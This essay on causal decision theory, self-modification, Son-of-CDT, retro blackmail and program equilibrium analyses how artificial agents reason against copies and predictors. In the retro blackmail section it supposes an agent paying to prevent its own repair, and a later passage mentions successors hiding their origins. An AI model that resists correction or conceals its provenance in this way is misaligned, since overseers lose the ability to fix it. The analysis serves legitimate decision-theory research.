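Suppose nothing distinguishes the two players after the copying, so the agent must write one rule for both. The rule may still leave the act to chance. If each player cooperates with probability *p*, independently of the other, then either player can expect

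2*p*² + 0 × *p*(1 − *p*) + 3(1 − *p*)*p* + 1(1 − *p*)² = 1 + *p*.

The expected payoff, 1 + *p*, rises with the probability of cooperating, *p*, so the best rule is to cooperate for certain. If the players' random devices always agree, the expected payoff is 2*p* + 1(1 − *p*), which is also 1 + *p*.

The best rule can be different in other prisoner's dilemmas. For independent players, it is to cooperate with certainty when two cooperators get at least as much in total as a defector and a cooperator (2*R* ≥ *T* + *S*). Here the totals are 4 and 3. In the game with a $1,000,000 prize for a lone defector, the CDT agent would make each player defect with a probability just under one half, as Hofstadter's superrational players do.

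The agent has more options if the players can tell which of them is which. *Causal decision theory is unsatisfactory* presents the copy game as a trade between a player in a red room and a player in a green one, with payoffs in dollars that are one hundred times those used here. The post notes that the colours make the game slightly asymmetrical, and suggests that anyone who objects imagine writing a program that cannot distinguish red from green and will play against a copy of itself. But a CDT agent that could write a program able to see the colours would first consider whether it could gain by doing so.

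Suppose that one player will know it is the original and the other will know it is the copy. There are now four programs that leave nothing to chance:

| Program | Original gets | Copy gets | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both cooperate** | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| **Original defects, copy cooperates** | 3 | 0 | 1.5 |
| **Original cooperates, copy defects** | 0 | 3 | 1.5 |
| **Both defect** | 1 | 1 | 1 |

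The best program depends on whose payoff the agent cares about. In the game, each player cares only about its own payoff. But before the copying there is only one agent, and the game's description doesn't specify whether it should regard both later players as itself. If it cares only about the original, it will make the original defect and the copy cooperate, which gives the original a payoff of 3. If it cares equally about both, or thinks it is equally likely to turn out to be either, it will make both cooperate.

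An agent can also fall between these extremes, giving weight *w* to the original's payoff and 1 − *w* to the copy's. Exploiting the copy is worth 3*w* and mutual cooperation is worth 2, so the agent exploits its copy if *w* is more than two thirds.

The remedy therefore leads to mutual cooperation only if the players cannot tell themselves apart or the agent cares enough about its copy, and CDT guarantees neither condition. A defender can fairly reply that exact copies with the same inputs cannot tell themselves apart, so the remedy still works in the original puzzle. The result is also not unique to CDT, because an updateless agent that cared only about the original would compare the same four policies and choose to exploit the copy.

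The agent must also decide how widely its new rule should apply. A rule of cooperating with everyone would do well against its copy but would lose one unit in every game against a stranger whose move it does not influence. The agent could avoid that loss by limiting the rule to this game with this copy, but it would then have to write another rule for the next such game.

Soares and Fallenstein describe the general procedure that a CDT agent would choose at a time *t*. Others call this procedure Son-of-CDT. From then on, the agent does whatever would have been best according to causal reasoning from its position at *t*. When it meets a copy, it picks the act its earlier self would have chosen for it, given everything that self could still influence, instead of considering only what its present act will cause. If the copy was made after *t*, the earlier self could influence both players, so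 the agent cooperates. Unlike TDT and UDT agents, it will still defect against a copy that already existed at *t*.

### Who defends the remedy

Philosophers first worked out the idea for Newcomb's problem. Soares and Fallenstein credit Simon Burgess with explaining, in 2004, why a CDT agent would pay for the chance to precommit. Burgess divides the problem into two stages. In the first, which lasts until the predictor has gathered her information, you can still influence whether she puts in the million, so you should commit to taking one box. After that, your choice no longer affects what is in the box, and Burgess holds that the evidence then favours taking both. In the copy game, the first stage ends when the copy is made.

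In *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, Schwarz calls it uncontroversial that you should commit yourself to one-boxing if you can do so before the prediction. Your later self then takes one box automatically, without deciding to. A causal decision theorist can likewise say that a rational agent may end up cooperating with its copy because of what it did earlier, even though no rational agent would decide to cooperate once the game had begun.

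Schwarz takes this notion of binding from Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne's *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (2003). They are causal decision theorists, and they show that an agent sometimes needs to bind itself even when nobody is predicting or copying it. In one of their puzzles, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve one at a time, ever faster, so that he soon finishes. Eve may take any finite number without penalty, but if she takes infinitely many, she must leave the Garden of Eden.

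Meacham divides the apple into pieces of a half, a quarter, an eighth and so on. Each piece is worth its size to Eve, and leaving the Garden is worth −10. Whatever she does about the other pieces, taking this one gives her a little more apple and doesn't change whether she takes infinitely many. If she believes that her choice about one piece doesn't influence her choices about the others, she takes them all and ends with 1 − 10 = −9, which is worse than the 0 she would get by refusing every piece.

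If Eve can bind herself at the start to take the first ten pieces and no more, she gets almost the whole apple and stays in the Garden. A plan that she can still abandon won't help her, because after ten pieces she has the same reason to take the eleventh as she had to take the others. Ulysses similarly had himself tied to the mast so that he could not steer towards the Sirens, but he expected their song to distort what he wanted. Eve wants the same things throughout, as does an agent that plays against its copy.

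Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that Eve is rational and suffers only because she cannot bind herself. They also consider a version in which a separate adviser decides about each piece. An adviser who thinks the others are like him could refuse his piece because doing so would make him more confident that they will refuse theirs. As causal decision theorists, Arntzenius and colleagues say they cannot approve of this reasoning. They would presumably also reject the reasoning of a player who cooperated because its copy was sure to do the same.

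On LessWrong, some defenders of the remedy propose a single commitment for every case, which is to act in each decision problem as one would wish to have committed to act. Some suggest that the right set of commitments would turn CDT into one of the newer theories. An agent that could adopt this commitment in full might well behave like a UDT agent. But CDT gives the agent a reason to adopt it only for what the agent can still influence, and that reason supports only Son-of-CDT.

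### What the remedy requires

The agent must think the game is possible, but it need not be certain of it. Suppose that modifying itself lowers the agent's payoff by *c*, and that it assigns probability *e* to being copied and made to play. The modification adds 1 to its payoff if this happens and nothing if it does not, so it is worthwhile when *e* is greater than *c*. If *c* is 0.02, the chance must be more than 2 per cent. If *c* is zero and the change affects nothing else, any chance above zero is enough.

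According to Schwarz, the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn recommends that agents bind themselves in case they face Newcomb's problem, even if they have no particular warning of it. Schwarz doubts that such agents would do better on the whole, and he invents a case called Newcomb's Revenge to show why. There is again a transparent box with $1,000 and an opaque one, but a demon has worked out what you would do in the *original* problem and put $1,000,000 in the opaque box only if you would have taken both boxes there. Everyone takes both boxes in the new case. Those disposed to one-box in the original problem get $1,000, and those disposed to two-box get $1,001,000.

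Schwarz sees no reason to consider this story more far-fetched or less fair than the original. One could tell a similar story about copies, in which a stranger reads an agent's program and rewards the agent only if it would defect against its copy. An agent that did not know which of these games it was likely to face could not tell whether binding itself to cooperate would help.

A reader of Schwarz's post replied that people often decide how far to trust others by judging their character, so problems like Newcomb's are common, while vengeful demons are rare. Schwarz answered that this may depend on a simplistic picture of what people want. Real people also care about the other player, their own integrity and their reputation, so their choices may not have the payoffs the problem requires. In any case, Schwarz's objection does not affect an agent that knows someone is about to copy it, because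 that agent has specific evidence that it will play the copy game and none that it will meet a stranger who rewards defectors.

The agent also needs a way to bind itself. For a program, this may be as simple as a stored instruction that it checks first. If the instruction covers the present case, the program follows it. Otherwise, it calculates as CDT requires. The instruction must also apply to later changes to the program. If the two players could still edit their own code and used CDT to decide how, each would delete the instruction and defect.

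The binding does not have to be perfect in the copy game, though it must be very nearly perfect in Eve's case. Arntzenius and colleagues point out that if she had even one chance in ten million of taking each later piece despite her commitment, independently each time, she would almost certainly take infinitely many. In the copy game only two acts matter. If each player keeps the commitment with probability *p* and otherwise defects, the agent's expected payoff is 1 + *p*. A commitment that holds nine times out of ten therefore gives an expected payoff of 1.9, far better than the 1 from mutual defection.

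An irrevocable commitment may also turn out badly when the agent learns something new. If the copying goes wrong and the other player is a defector, an agent bound to cooperate in its next game will get 0 instead of 1. The agent can include exceptions, but only for the mishaps it foresees. Son-of-CDT should work better, because the later self works out what the earlier self would have wanted in the circumstances that actually arise.

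Finally, the opportunity must come in time, which here means before the copying.

### Agents that can only resolve

A common objection is that people can rarely bind themselves in the required sense. Someone can lock her phone in a safe with a timer, but few choices allow anything similar. Most of what people call precommitment is only a resolution, which a CDT agent would abandon once it faced its copy.

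Defenders of CDT reply that this is a fact about people, not about the theory. If people are bad at binding themselves, they have a reason to get better at it. They can already do it to some extent, since someone walking to the shops does not reconsider the trip at every step. Habits and a settled character can make a person more likely to do as she planned.

The reply is good for artificial agents that can edit their own code. It is less convincing for people, because a resolution to cooperate helps a person only to the extent that she does not follow CDT when she plays. Suppose she and her copy both resolve to cooperate, and each has a 60 per cent chance of keeping the resolution. Her expected payoff is 1.6, which is better than 1. But whenever she keeps her resolution after weighing the options, she chooses an act that is wrong according to CDT.

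Meacham makes a similar point by distinguishing two senses of "binding". It might mean having an extra act available now that leads directly to the outcome of a whole plan, or having the willpower to carry out whatever one has planned. Agents who always choose as CDT requires need the extra act. Willpower alone cannot help them, because they would have to violate CDT to carry out a plan that goes against it.

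This leads Meacham to question whether the missing act excuses CDT. He calls the excuse the Binding Principle, which says that if a theory gives a counterintuitive result only for agents who cannot bind themselves, the result does not count against the theory. He objects that an agent with an extra act faces a different decision problem, so the excuse shows only that a CDT agent would have been fine in that other problem.

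He compares the excuse to one that some defenders of CDT offer for the man in Damascus, who would have an even chance of survival if he could choose by flipping a coin that Death cannot predict. The coin would help, but a man without one still needs to know what to do. Knowing everything would help too, but nobody thinks that this excuses a theory's bad advice to people who don't.

Meacham does accept a weaker excuse, that it would be unreasonable to hold a bad result against CDT in particular if no theory could avoid that result without binding. This excuse does not apply to the copy game, because an EDT or TDT agent gets 2 against its copy without binding itself. A causal decision theorist can still deny that 1 is a bad result for an agent whose copy defects, but this relies on the original defence of defection, and an agent's ability to rewrite itself beforehand adds nothing to that defence.

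## When the copy already exists

A CDT agent that rewrites itself before anyone copies it changes both players with one act. Once the copy exists, the agent can change only itself, so it calculates that rewriting itself to cooperate would lower its own payoff. This is the main objection to the claim that self-modification makes a new decision theory unnecessary.

### The second chance

Soares and Fallenstein make the point with the second chance in their timeline:

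1. The agent has a chance to rewrite itself.
2. Someone copies it.
3. Each of the two agents has a chance to rewrite itself.
4. They play the prisoner's dilemma.

A CDT agent will use the chance to change itself at step 1, because the copy will inherit the change. But suppose it misses that chance, perhaps because it hasn't yet heard about the game, and at step 3 it considers rewriting itself to cooperate. If the other agent rewrites itself, the agent will get 2 by doing the same and 3 by staying as it is. If the other agent stays as it is, the agent will get 0 by rewriting itself and 1 by staying as it is. These are the payoffs of the game, so the agent faces the same dilemma one step early. Under CDT, neither agent should rewrite itself, so both defect and get 1.

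Other ways of binding oneself don't help. The agent could hand its move to a machine that always cooperates, or arrange to pay a large fine if it defects. If it does, its copy will make the same arrangement, but neither arrangement causes the other. A CDT agent therefore calculates that any such arrangement would lose it one unit. It also doesn't matter how many chances the agents have to bind themselves, or how long before the game those chances come, if they all come after the copying.

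A TDT or EDT agent does not need the second chance, since it would cooperate at step 4 anyway.

### Why the earlier and later selves disagree

Here, CDT's optimization target changes between step 1 and step 3, when the agent loses its influence over the copy's move. This change gives the earlier self a reason to bind the later one. Soares and Fallenstein conclude that an agent told to maximise expected utility must also be told how to work out what would happen if it acted differently.

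The later self has no reason to be grateful for the precommitment. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers*, an online guide, gives an example from Newcomb's problem. A CDT agent that expects Omega to visit might pay $100, or even $100,000, for an assistant who will threaten to shoot it if it takes both boxes. Once Omega has made its prediction and left, the agent would pay another $100 to send the assistant away, if it unexpectedly had the chance. It would do this even if it believed that Omega had foreseen the second payment and left the opaque box empty, because it could then also take the other box, which holds $1,000.

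The same thing can happen with copies. Suppose the agent pays half a unit before the copying to bind itself to cooperate. After the copying, someone unexpectedly offers each player a release for another half unit. Each calculates that defecting will bring it one unit more, so both accept and defect. The original ends with 1 − ½ − ½ = 0, which is less than it would have got without binding itself.

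Arbital compares this to paying $1 to throw a switch and then another $1 to throw it back, a well-known kind of inconsistency that economists usually take as a sign of irrationality. A causal decision theorist can answer that each payment was sensible when the agent made it, because each bought something the agent could still influence. But people who change their minds sensibly have usually learned something unexpected. The CDT agent could have predicted from the start that it would want its release, even if it did not expect anyone to offer one.

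### Twins that nobody copied

In the four-step timeline, the remedy works at step 1. Some pairs of agents never have such an opportunity.

Suppose two civilisations build artificial agents so far apart that no signal has ever passed between them. The agents spread outwards, meet, and have to play a single prisoner's dilemma. They discover that, by coincidence, they run identical programs. There was never an earlier agent whose choice would have caused both moves. Each agent could only ever influence its own move, so a CDT agent never had a reason to bind itself to cooperate with the other.

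With ordinary copies, one commitment made before the copying would have covered both players. Here there was never a time when one commitment would have covered both, so it does not help to ask what the agent would have committed itself to earlier. The builders were in the same position as the agents. Each wrote one player's program and had no effect on the other's, so by causal reasoning each should have built a defector.

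The two agents' choices will still match, just as calculators from unrelated factories give the same answer to the same multiplication. A TDT agent therefore cooperates with the stranger as it would with a copy.

Nobody thinks this is likely. Some people who would cooperate after finding identical code doubt that two independently designed systems would be similar enough for one's choice to reveal much about the other's. How much an imperfect match reveals depends on the systems. The perfect case still matters because it shows that early binding cannot do everything critics want from a new theory. Their argument against defection relies only on the match between the players, not on its origin, so if it is sound for copies, it is also sound for these twins. In this case, a defender of CDT cannot reply that the agent should have rewritten itself sooner.

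### Son-of-CDT

Son-of-CDT, the procedure that a CDT agent would choose to turn itself into, treats links between agents differently according to when they formed. Arbital explains this with an agent that starts out using CDT and gains the power to rewrite itself at 7am. The agent considers what it should do later that day in Newcomb's problem and against a clone of itself. Its answers depend on when Omega scanned it and when someone cloned it:

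| | Before 7am | After 7am |
|---|---|---|
| **Omega scans the agent** | Take both boxes | Take one box |
| **Someone clones the agent** | Defect | Cooperate |

The agent does not have to know in advance which of these problems it will face. It can adopt a general rule of respecting any link that forms after the rewriting and ignoring any link that formed before. Arbital calls the family that includes TDT, UDT and FDT "logical decision theory". Son-of-CDT applies logical decision theory to the later links and CDT to the earlier ones.

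The earlier links need not be weaker. If Omega scans the agent at 6am, it can foresee that the agent will rewrite itself at 7am and predict the final choice as well as it could from a scan at 8am. A clone made at 6am will also gain the power to rewrite itself and will turn itself into the same program.

Suppose someone clones the agent at 6am and again at 8am. By 9am, the original and both clones are running Son-of-CDT. The original cooperates with the second clone and gets 2. The original and the first clone defect against each other, so the original gets 1, even though it is just as certain that the first clone will choose as it does as it is about the second.

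The agent cannot remove the difference by rewriting itself again. According to Arbital's *Son of CDT*, any further agents that a Son-of-CDT agent creates will also check whether someone's knowledge of them comes from before or after the time when the CDT agent first wrote new code. An agent created years later could therefore still defect because of something that happened before 7am on that first day.

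Arbital finds this suspicious and compares it to a theory of evidence that is sensible except that it tells us always to believe Fred from accounting. A defender of CDT can reply that 7am is not arbitrary in this way, because that is when the agent gained control over its later behaviour. In any case, a theory can be stable and still be bad. As Arbital acknowledges, an agent that always takes the first option in alphabetical order would choose to keep that rule, since "alphabetical" comes before "causal" and "logical".

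### Whether a CDT agent would write the exception

Some people have questioned whether a CDT agent has any motive to treat the earlier links differently. They argue that at 7am the agent is choosing a program rather than a move. If it adopts TDT, then Omega, which knew at 6:59am that it would do so, will have foreseen that it would take one box and will have put in the million. An exception for earlier predictions seems to complicate the program and lose the agent the million.

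But the CDT agent reasons at 7am that Omega made its prediction at 6:59am, so nothing the agent writes now can affect that prediction. With the exception, the agent will take both boxes and get $1,000 more than without it, whatever Omega predicted.

The calculation for copies is similar. Let *p* be the agent's probability that an older copy, made before the rewriting, will cooperate. The agent can expect these payoffs from three programs:

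| Program | Against a later copy | Against an older copy |
|---|---|---|
| **CDT, unchanged** | 1 | 2*p* + 1 |
| **TDT** | 2 | 2*p* |
| **TDT with the exception** | 2 | 2*p* + 1 |

Cooperating with an older copy lowers the agent's payoff by 1 whatever that copy does, so the agent has a motive to write the exception. The older copy has the same motive. Both write it, so *p* is 0 and each gets 1, whereas each would have got 2 if both had adopted TDT without the exception. An agent that already followed TDT would count this as a reason to leave the exception out, but a CDT agent does not, because leaving it out would not cause the other agent to do the same.

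The disagreement partly comes from an ambiguity about self-modification. The calculation assumes that the agent can write any program it likes, including one with a rule for a single special case. If it could only pick a general theory from a short list, it might have to accept some losses. Suppose the list contains only CDT and TDT, and the agent expects to play *m* games against older copies and *n* against later ones. By switching to TDT it would gain *n* units and lose *m*, so it will switch if *n* is greater than *m*. It would then cooperate with its older copies too, but only because keeping CDT would lose it more in the games against later copies.

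On LessWrong, one participant doubted the usual description of Son-of-CDT for another reason. The participant considered a CDT agent that wants to produce as many paperclips as possible. It can keep control, or hand it to a successor that follows logical decision theory either throughout or with an exception for links that formed before the handover. The successor without the exception would do better in problems like Newcomb's, including those with earlier links, so it would gain more resources and make more paperclips. The participant argued that the CDT agent would therefore choose that successor.

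This overlooks what the CDT agent thinks its choice can cause. If the predictor has already finished, the agent expects a successor with the exception to make slightly more paperclips. The participant later agreed that the argument assumed starting a successor would force the predictor to predict again. If that happened, the new prediction would come after the handover, and a successor with the exception would respect it too.

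The thread also raises a more lasting objection, that the best successor depends on what the agent expects to meet. If the agent expects someone to give large rewards to agents that choose alphabetically, it may turn itself into one. Son-of-CDT is therefore whatever program the CDT agent expects to have the best effects, and that program may not follow any simple rule. Arbital's description seems right when other agents respond only to what the program does or would do, as Omega and a clone do.

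### Retro blackmail

In the examples so far, a Son-of-CDT agent has lost one unit to an older copy or missed out on Omega's million. Soares and Fallenstein argue that someone could deliberately exploit the agent if they had its original source code.

The first case is ordinary blackmail. As in evidential blackmail, a researcher obtains the source code of a rich artificial agent and can predict it perfectly. She has built a computer virus that would cause a market crash and cost each of them at least $150 million. Once released, the virus lies dormant for a day, and the agent can stop it only by sending her $100 million. Because she does not want to lose money, she will release it only if she is confident that the agent will pay.

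Once the virus is out, a CDT agent pays, since losing $100 million is better than losing $150 million. The researcher can foresee this, so she releases the virus. She would never threaten an agent that was certain to refuse. So if the CDT agent can rewrite itself before she gets its code, it will make itself refuse, because she will then read the new program and not release the virus.

In retro blackmail, the researcher has the agent's *original* code, from before any rewriting. The agent knows she has it, and she knows the agent has a chance to rewrite itself before she decides whether to release the virus. She works out from the original code alone whether and how the agent will rewrite itself, and then whether it will pay.

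To make her prediction, she in effect studies an older copy of the agent. Call this the modelled agent. The real agent's losses, in millions of dollars, depend on what both of them do:

| | Modelled agent makes itself refuse | Modelled agent does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Real agent makes itself refuse** | 0 | 150 |
| **Real agent does not** | 0 | 100 |

If the modelled agent makes itself refuse, the researcher gives up, and the real agent loses nothing whether or not it does the same. If the modelled agent does not, she releases the virus, and the real agent loses $100 million by paying, or $150 million if it has made itself unable to pay. The real agent reasons causally that it cannot affect what the modelled agent does, so making itself refuse can only hurt it. It therefore leaves itself as it is. The researcher predicts this, releases the virus and collects the money.

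The agent might even pay to avoid the repair. Let *q* be the probability it assigns to the modelled agent making itself refuse. The expected cost of the repair is 50(1 − *q*) million dollars. If the agent is certain that the modelled agent will not make the change, *q* is 0 and the cost is $50 million. Soares and Fallenstein point out that it would then pay $49 million to stop anyone from repairing it. Including its payment to the researcher, it would lose $149 million, which it considers better than losing $150 million. An agent that treated the modelled agent's choice as tied to its own would make the repair and lose nothing.

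The outcome depends on which version of the code the researcher uses, not on when she gets it. Suppose the agent foresees her plan before she has any code, but knows that she will later find an old backup of the original program. Changing its own code now won't alter the backup, so a CDT agent still declines to rewrite itself. If she were going to inspect the current program before deciding whether to blackmail the agent, rewriting itself would influence her decision, and the CDT agent would do it. The blackmail therefore works only if an early version has survived and the researcher can work out from it how the agent will later change itself.

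Choosing a whole policy does not solve the problem either. An updateless version of CDT refuses to pay in the ordinary case, because it evaluates the policy as if the researcher had not yet made her prediction. But Soares and Fallenstein say it still pays in retro blackmail, because even from its first moment the agent has no causal influence over a prediction based on its original code. In this respect, it is like the twins that nobody copied.

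### Whether anyone has modelled the earlier self

The usual reply is that such cases are too rare to matter. Schmied, in *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*, suggests that people should commit now to doing whatever it would have been good to commit to earlier. A commitment that starts now could have the same gap as Son-of-CDT and leave out everything that came before. Schmied answers that people face "basically no Son-of-CDT issue", because nobody has been predicting their earlier selves closely enough. To exploit the gap, a predictor would have had to tell whether someone was going to make this commitment or adopt FDT outright, and the two are so similar that this is hard to imagine.

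For people, this seems right. Nobody keeps a copy of a person's brain from before she first thought about decision theory. Schmied thinks the same is probably true of almost any agent that comes to see the value of such a commitment, but this is less convincing for software. Programmers routinely keep old versions of a program, and someone who has one can run it as often as they like. Besides an old version to run, retro blackmail mainly requires great skill at prediction.

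The reply also covers only predictors, but two agents can be linked because they reason alike, even if neither has modelled the other. Schmied first made an exception for people who might cooperate with similar reasoners in distant parts of the universe. He withdrew it in the LessWrong discussion of *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* after a commenter pressed him, because he could no longer see how this case differed from the prisoner's dilemma against a twin. He decided that in both cases an agent needs only the right account of how the other's choice depends on its own. Another commenter replied that an agent's willingness to set aside what it has already learned could still matter with distant reasoners, because an agent that did so might have to give more weight to values unlike its own.

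A causal decision theorist can't use Schmied's answer here. An agent that accepts evidential or logical dependence can cooperate with a distant twin without an earlier commitment, but a CDT agent can't. Committing now won't help the CDT agent, because the commitment doesn't influence the twin. The rarity of good predictors doesn't help it either when it faces agents that are simply like it.

### Accepting the result

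A causal decision theorist can also accept that an agent that missed its first chance should defect and should not rewrite itself. Arbital quotes a dialogue by Joyce about a version of Newcomb's problem in which a psychologist puts a million dollars in the accounts of the kind of people who refuse a sure $1,000. Rachel follows CDT and takes the $1,000, while Irene refuses it and becomes rich. When Irene asks whether Rachel wishes she were that kind of person, Rachel can admit that she does, but in Joyce's words she is "wishing for Irene's options, not sanctioning her choice".

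An agent at step 3 can give the same answer. It may wish that it had rewritten itself at step 1, or that it were the kind of agent whose copies cooperate. Either way, it is wishing for a better opponent, as any player would. That does not mean it should cooperate with the opponent it has. Schwarz likewise accepts that most people who choose rationally in such a case end up poorer.

Arbital replies, much as Carlsmith does about copies, that Rachel has not yet finished the reasoning that settles her type, so she controls her type as much as her act. Rachel could answer that her act has effects in the future, whereas the psychologist has already made the prediction.

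Accepting this is consistent, but defenders of CDT who do so can no longer say that a sensible CDT agent will get 2. The agent gets only 1 against an older copy or an unrelated twin, so they must rely on the original defence of defection.

### Leaving the repair to the system

Soares and Fallenstein are more interested in whether programmers could leave a highly capable AI system to repair its own decision theory than in which theory deserves to be called rational. Such a system would judge each change by its current standard, so it would get better at pursuing its existing target without replacing it. A CDT agent would reject a change that made it cooperate with older copies or resist retro blackmail, because it would expect the change to make things worse. They conclude that programmers must give such a system a good way of evaluating its options as well as the right preferences.

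Some people find this worry exaggerated. They would build a system that uses CDT and shares our goals, then trust it to choose the successor it expected to serve those goals best. The system would mishandle only the links that formed before it could rewrite itself, and if it was the first of its kind, it might prevent any dangerous rival from appearing. They add that starting with CDT is more practical because people know how to write it down, while nobody has yet fully defined FDT.

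Their opponents answer that a rival could exploit the system's successors too. Suppose two agents must divide $10. One proposes a split, and if the other refuses it, both get nothing. A rival that follows logical decision theory might refuse anything less than $9.99 from a CDT agent or from any agent it builds. The CDT agent would think it cannot influence this policy, so it would build a successor that gives in. The rival profits from the policy because it can foresee this.

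It is unclear how a rival would decide whom to bully. If it bullied every agent that exists partly because of an earlier CDT user, it might have to bully everyone, since some human programmers and their ancestors have presumably reasoned causally. If it used a narrower test, a successor could try to evade it, for example by hiding its origins.

Old code poses a risk because someone could later use it to predict the system. If nobody has copied or studied a system before it can rewrite itself, it has few earlier links to mishandle, apart from any with agents that happen to reason as it does. But programmers who want to know how a system will behave run and test it before release, which creates early versions that others could use for prediction.

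## Commitments that the other player can read

A CDT agent that already has a copy gains nothing by binding itself to cooperate if the copy cannot see the commitment, but if the copy can read it before moving, this may influence the copy's move. Defenders of CDT therefore have a remedy that works after the copying, and even between strangers.

### Playing through programs

Game theorists study this remedy with a game in which each player submits a computer program instead of choosing a move directly. Each program receives the text of the other as input and outputs "cooperate" or "defect". The payoffs are those of the ordinary prisoner's dilemma. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different program while the other player's program stayed the same.

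The idea goes back to Ken Binmore, who suggested studying players who have their Gödel numbers, which encode their whole programs, written on their foreheads. Binmore thought cooperation was irrational even in this setting. But Preston McAfee, in an unpublished 1984 paper, and Howard (1988), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, independently found a program that cooperates with itself and never cooperates with a defector. Ariel Rubinstein discussed the same setting in *Modeling Bounded Rationality* (1998), and Tennenholtz (2004) named the idea in *Program Equilibrium* and proved a general theorem about it.

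Howard first considers a program that simulates its opponent and then picks the best reply. Two such programs would simulate each other forever. He avoids this with a program that only compares texts, cooperating if the other program is identical to itself and defecting otherwise.

Such a program needs a way to recognise its own text. It can't contain a complete copy of itself, because that copy would have to contain another copy, and so on. Howard solved this by writing the instructions twice, once as instructions and once in quotation marks. The program checks that the other program's text begins with the quoted passage and continues with the same passage in quotation marks. Howard printed a working 37-line version in BASIC.

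If one player submits this identity-test program, the other player's payoff depends on what it submits:

| Program submitted | Its move | Identity-test program's move | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The same identity-test program** | Cooperate | Cooperate | 2 |
| **Any other program that cooperates here** | Cooperate | Defect | 0 |
| **Any other program that defects here** | Defect | Defect | 1 |

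If both players submit the identity-test program, each therefore gets 2, and a player who switches to any other program gets at most 1. No program can get 3 against the identity-test program, because it cooperates only with a program that will also cooperate.

Howard also imagines a tournament with five copies of this program and five programs that always defect. Each program plays the other nine once. An always-defect program gets 1 from every game, or 9 in total. An identity-test program gets 2 from each of the four games against its own kind and 1 from each of the other five, or 13 in total.

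### Why causal reasoning is enough

The players in this game do not need TDT or UDT. A CDT agent choosing a program treats the other player's program as fixed, just as it treats the other player's move as fixed in the ordinary game. But the other player's program reads the agent's program and responds to it, so the agent's choice causally affects the other player's move.

Suppose the agent gives probability *q* to the other player submitting the identity-test program, and otherwise expects a program that always defects. Its expected payoffs are

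- identity-test program: 2*q* + 1(1 − *q*) = 1 + *q*
- always defect: 1

The identity-test program is better whenever *q* is above zero. In the ordinary game, defection was better by 1 whatever the agent believed about its copy.

This also changes how deliberation ends for an agent that knows it has an exact copy. In the ordinary game, an agent that leaned towards cooperation would return to defection. Here, an agent that leans towards the identity-test program becomes confident that its copy will submit it too. Submitting that program then brings 2 and submitting any other brings at most 1, so the agent has no reason to change its mind.

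The remedy still depends on binding the players to the programs they submit, so that they have nothing left to decide once the programs run. A player who could read the other program and then choose a move by CDT would defect, and a program that could predict this would not cooperate with that player.

Howard considers the objection that two players with the same program are one individual, so they are not playing a prisoner's dilemma. He replies that a program could compare only the subroutines that the two players use for this game, so two programs that differed in every other way would still cooperate. He adds that one could write two different programs that each recognise the other but not itself. In both cases each player still receives only its own payoff, so the cooperation doesn't come from adding the payoffs.

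### More than one equilibrium

Two programs that always defect are also a program equilibrium, because neither player can gain by switching to a different program when the other will defect regardless. More generally, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) prove in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* that for every equilibrium of the original game in which no player randomizes, the programs that always make those moves form a program equilibrium.

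Readable programs make cooperation possible for self-interested players but do not guarantee it. If a player expects the other to defect whatever happens, the identity-test program and always defecting both yield 1, so CDT is indifferent between them. Even a small probability that the other player will submit the identity-test program makes CDT prefer that program. But CDT could instead prefer always defecting if the other player might submit a program that cooperates only with the plain always-defect program, against which always defecting yields 3 and the identity-test program yields 1.

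Players can also cooperate unequally in equilibrium. Tennenholtz proves that a program equilibrium can give the players any payoffs that some pair of strategies would produce, provided that each player gets at least what it could secure if the other tried to minimize its payoff. In this game, a player can always secure 1 by defecting. Suppose both submit the same program, which makes the first player cooperate 60 per cent of the time and the second always cooperate, but defects if the two texts differ. The first player's expected payoff is 2.4 and the second's is 1.2. The second would prefer an equal arrangement, but if it alone switched programs, it would get at most 1.

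TDT agents that are exact copies can choose more easily between the two symmetrical pairs of programs. Each knows that both will submit the same program, so it compares a payoff of 2 if both submit identity-test programs with a payoff of 1 if both submit programs that always defect. But they would also cooperate if neither could read the other's program.

### Programs that search for proofs

Identity tests fail if the programs differ at all. Howard notes that adding spaces to a line creates a new type of program, which cooperates with its own type and defects against the original. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) makes the same point with an added comment that doesn't change what the program does. Exact copies would write the same text, but strangers would have to agree on every character beforehand.

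In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), Barasz, Christiano and colleagues use programs that reason about each other's behaviour instead of comparing texts. The simplest, FairBot, searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it, cooperates if it finds one, and otherwise defects. As long as the proof system proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

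It isn't obvious what two FairBots will do, since each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will. Barasz and colleagues show that they cooperate, even if their texts are different. In outline:

1. Let *A* be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates with the second, and *B* the statement that the second cooperates with the first.
2. If *A* has a proof, the second FairBot finds it and cooperates, so *B* is true. If *B* has a proof, *A* is true for the same reason.
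3. A proof of "*A* and *B*" would yield a proof of each. So if "*A* and *B*" has a proof, it is true.
4. The proof system can establish step 3 for itself from the texts of the two programs.
5. According to Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, a system that can prove "if this statement has a proof, it is true" can also prove the statement. The system therefore proves "*A* and *B*".
6. Both programs find the proof, so both cooperate.

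These steps do not require the two texts to match. The programs can be in different languages and can even use somewhat different proof systems. If a player replaces FairBot with a program that defects against FairBot, the other player's FairBot will find no proof of cooperation and will defect, so the first player will get at most 1.

Mutual defection would have been just as consistent, but the programs cooperate because FairBot looks for a proof of cooperation. Duclaux and colleagues study a program that instead cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other will defect. They prove that exchanging "cooperate" and "defect" throughout two programs also exchanges their moves. Two of these programs therefore defect against each other, because each finds a proof that the other will defect.

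Duclaux and colleagues use the same result to settle what happens when the mirror-image program meets a FairBot whose proofs are limited in length. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) left this question open in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*. The two programs must make opposite moves, and FairBot never cooperates with a defector, so FairBot defects and the other program cooperates. Duclaux and colleagues proved this for one proof system and checked the proof by computer.

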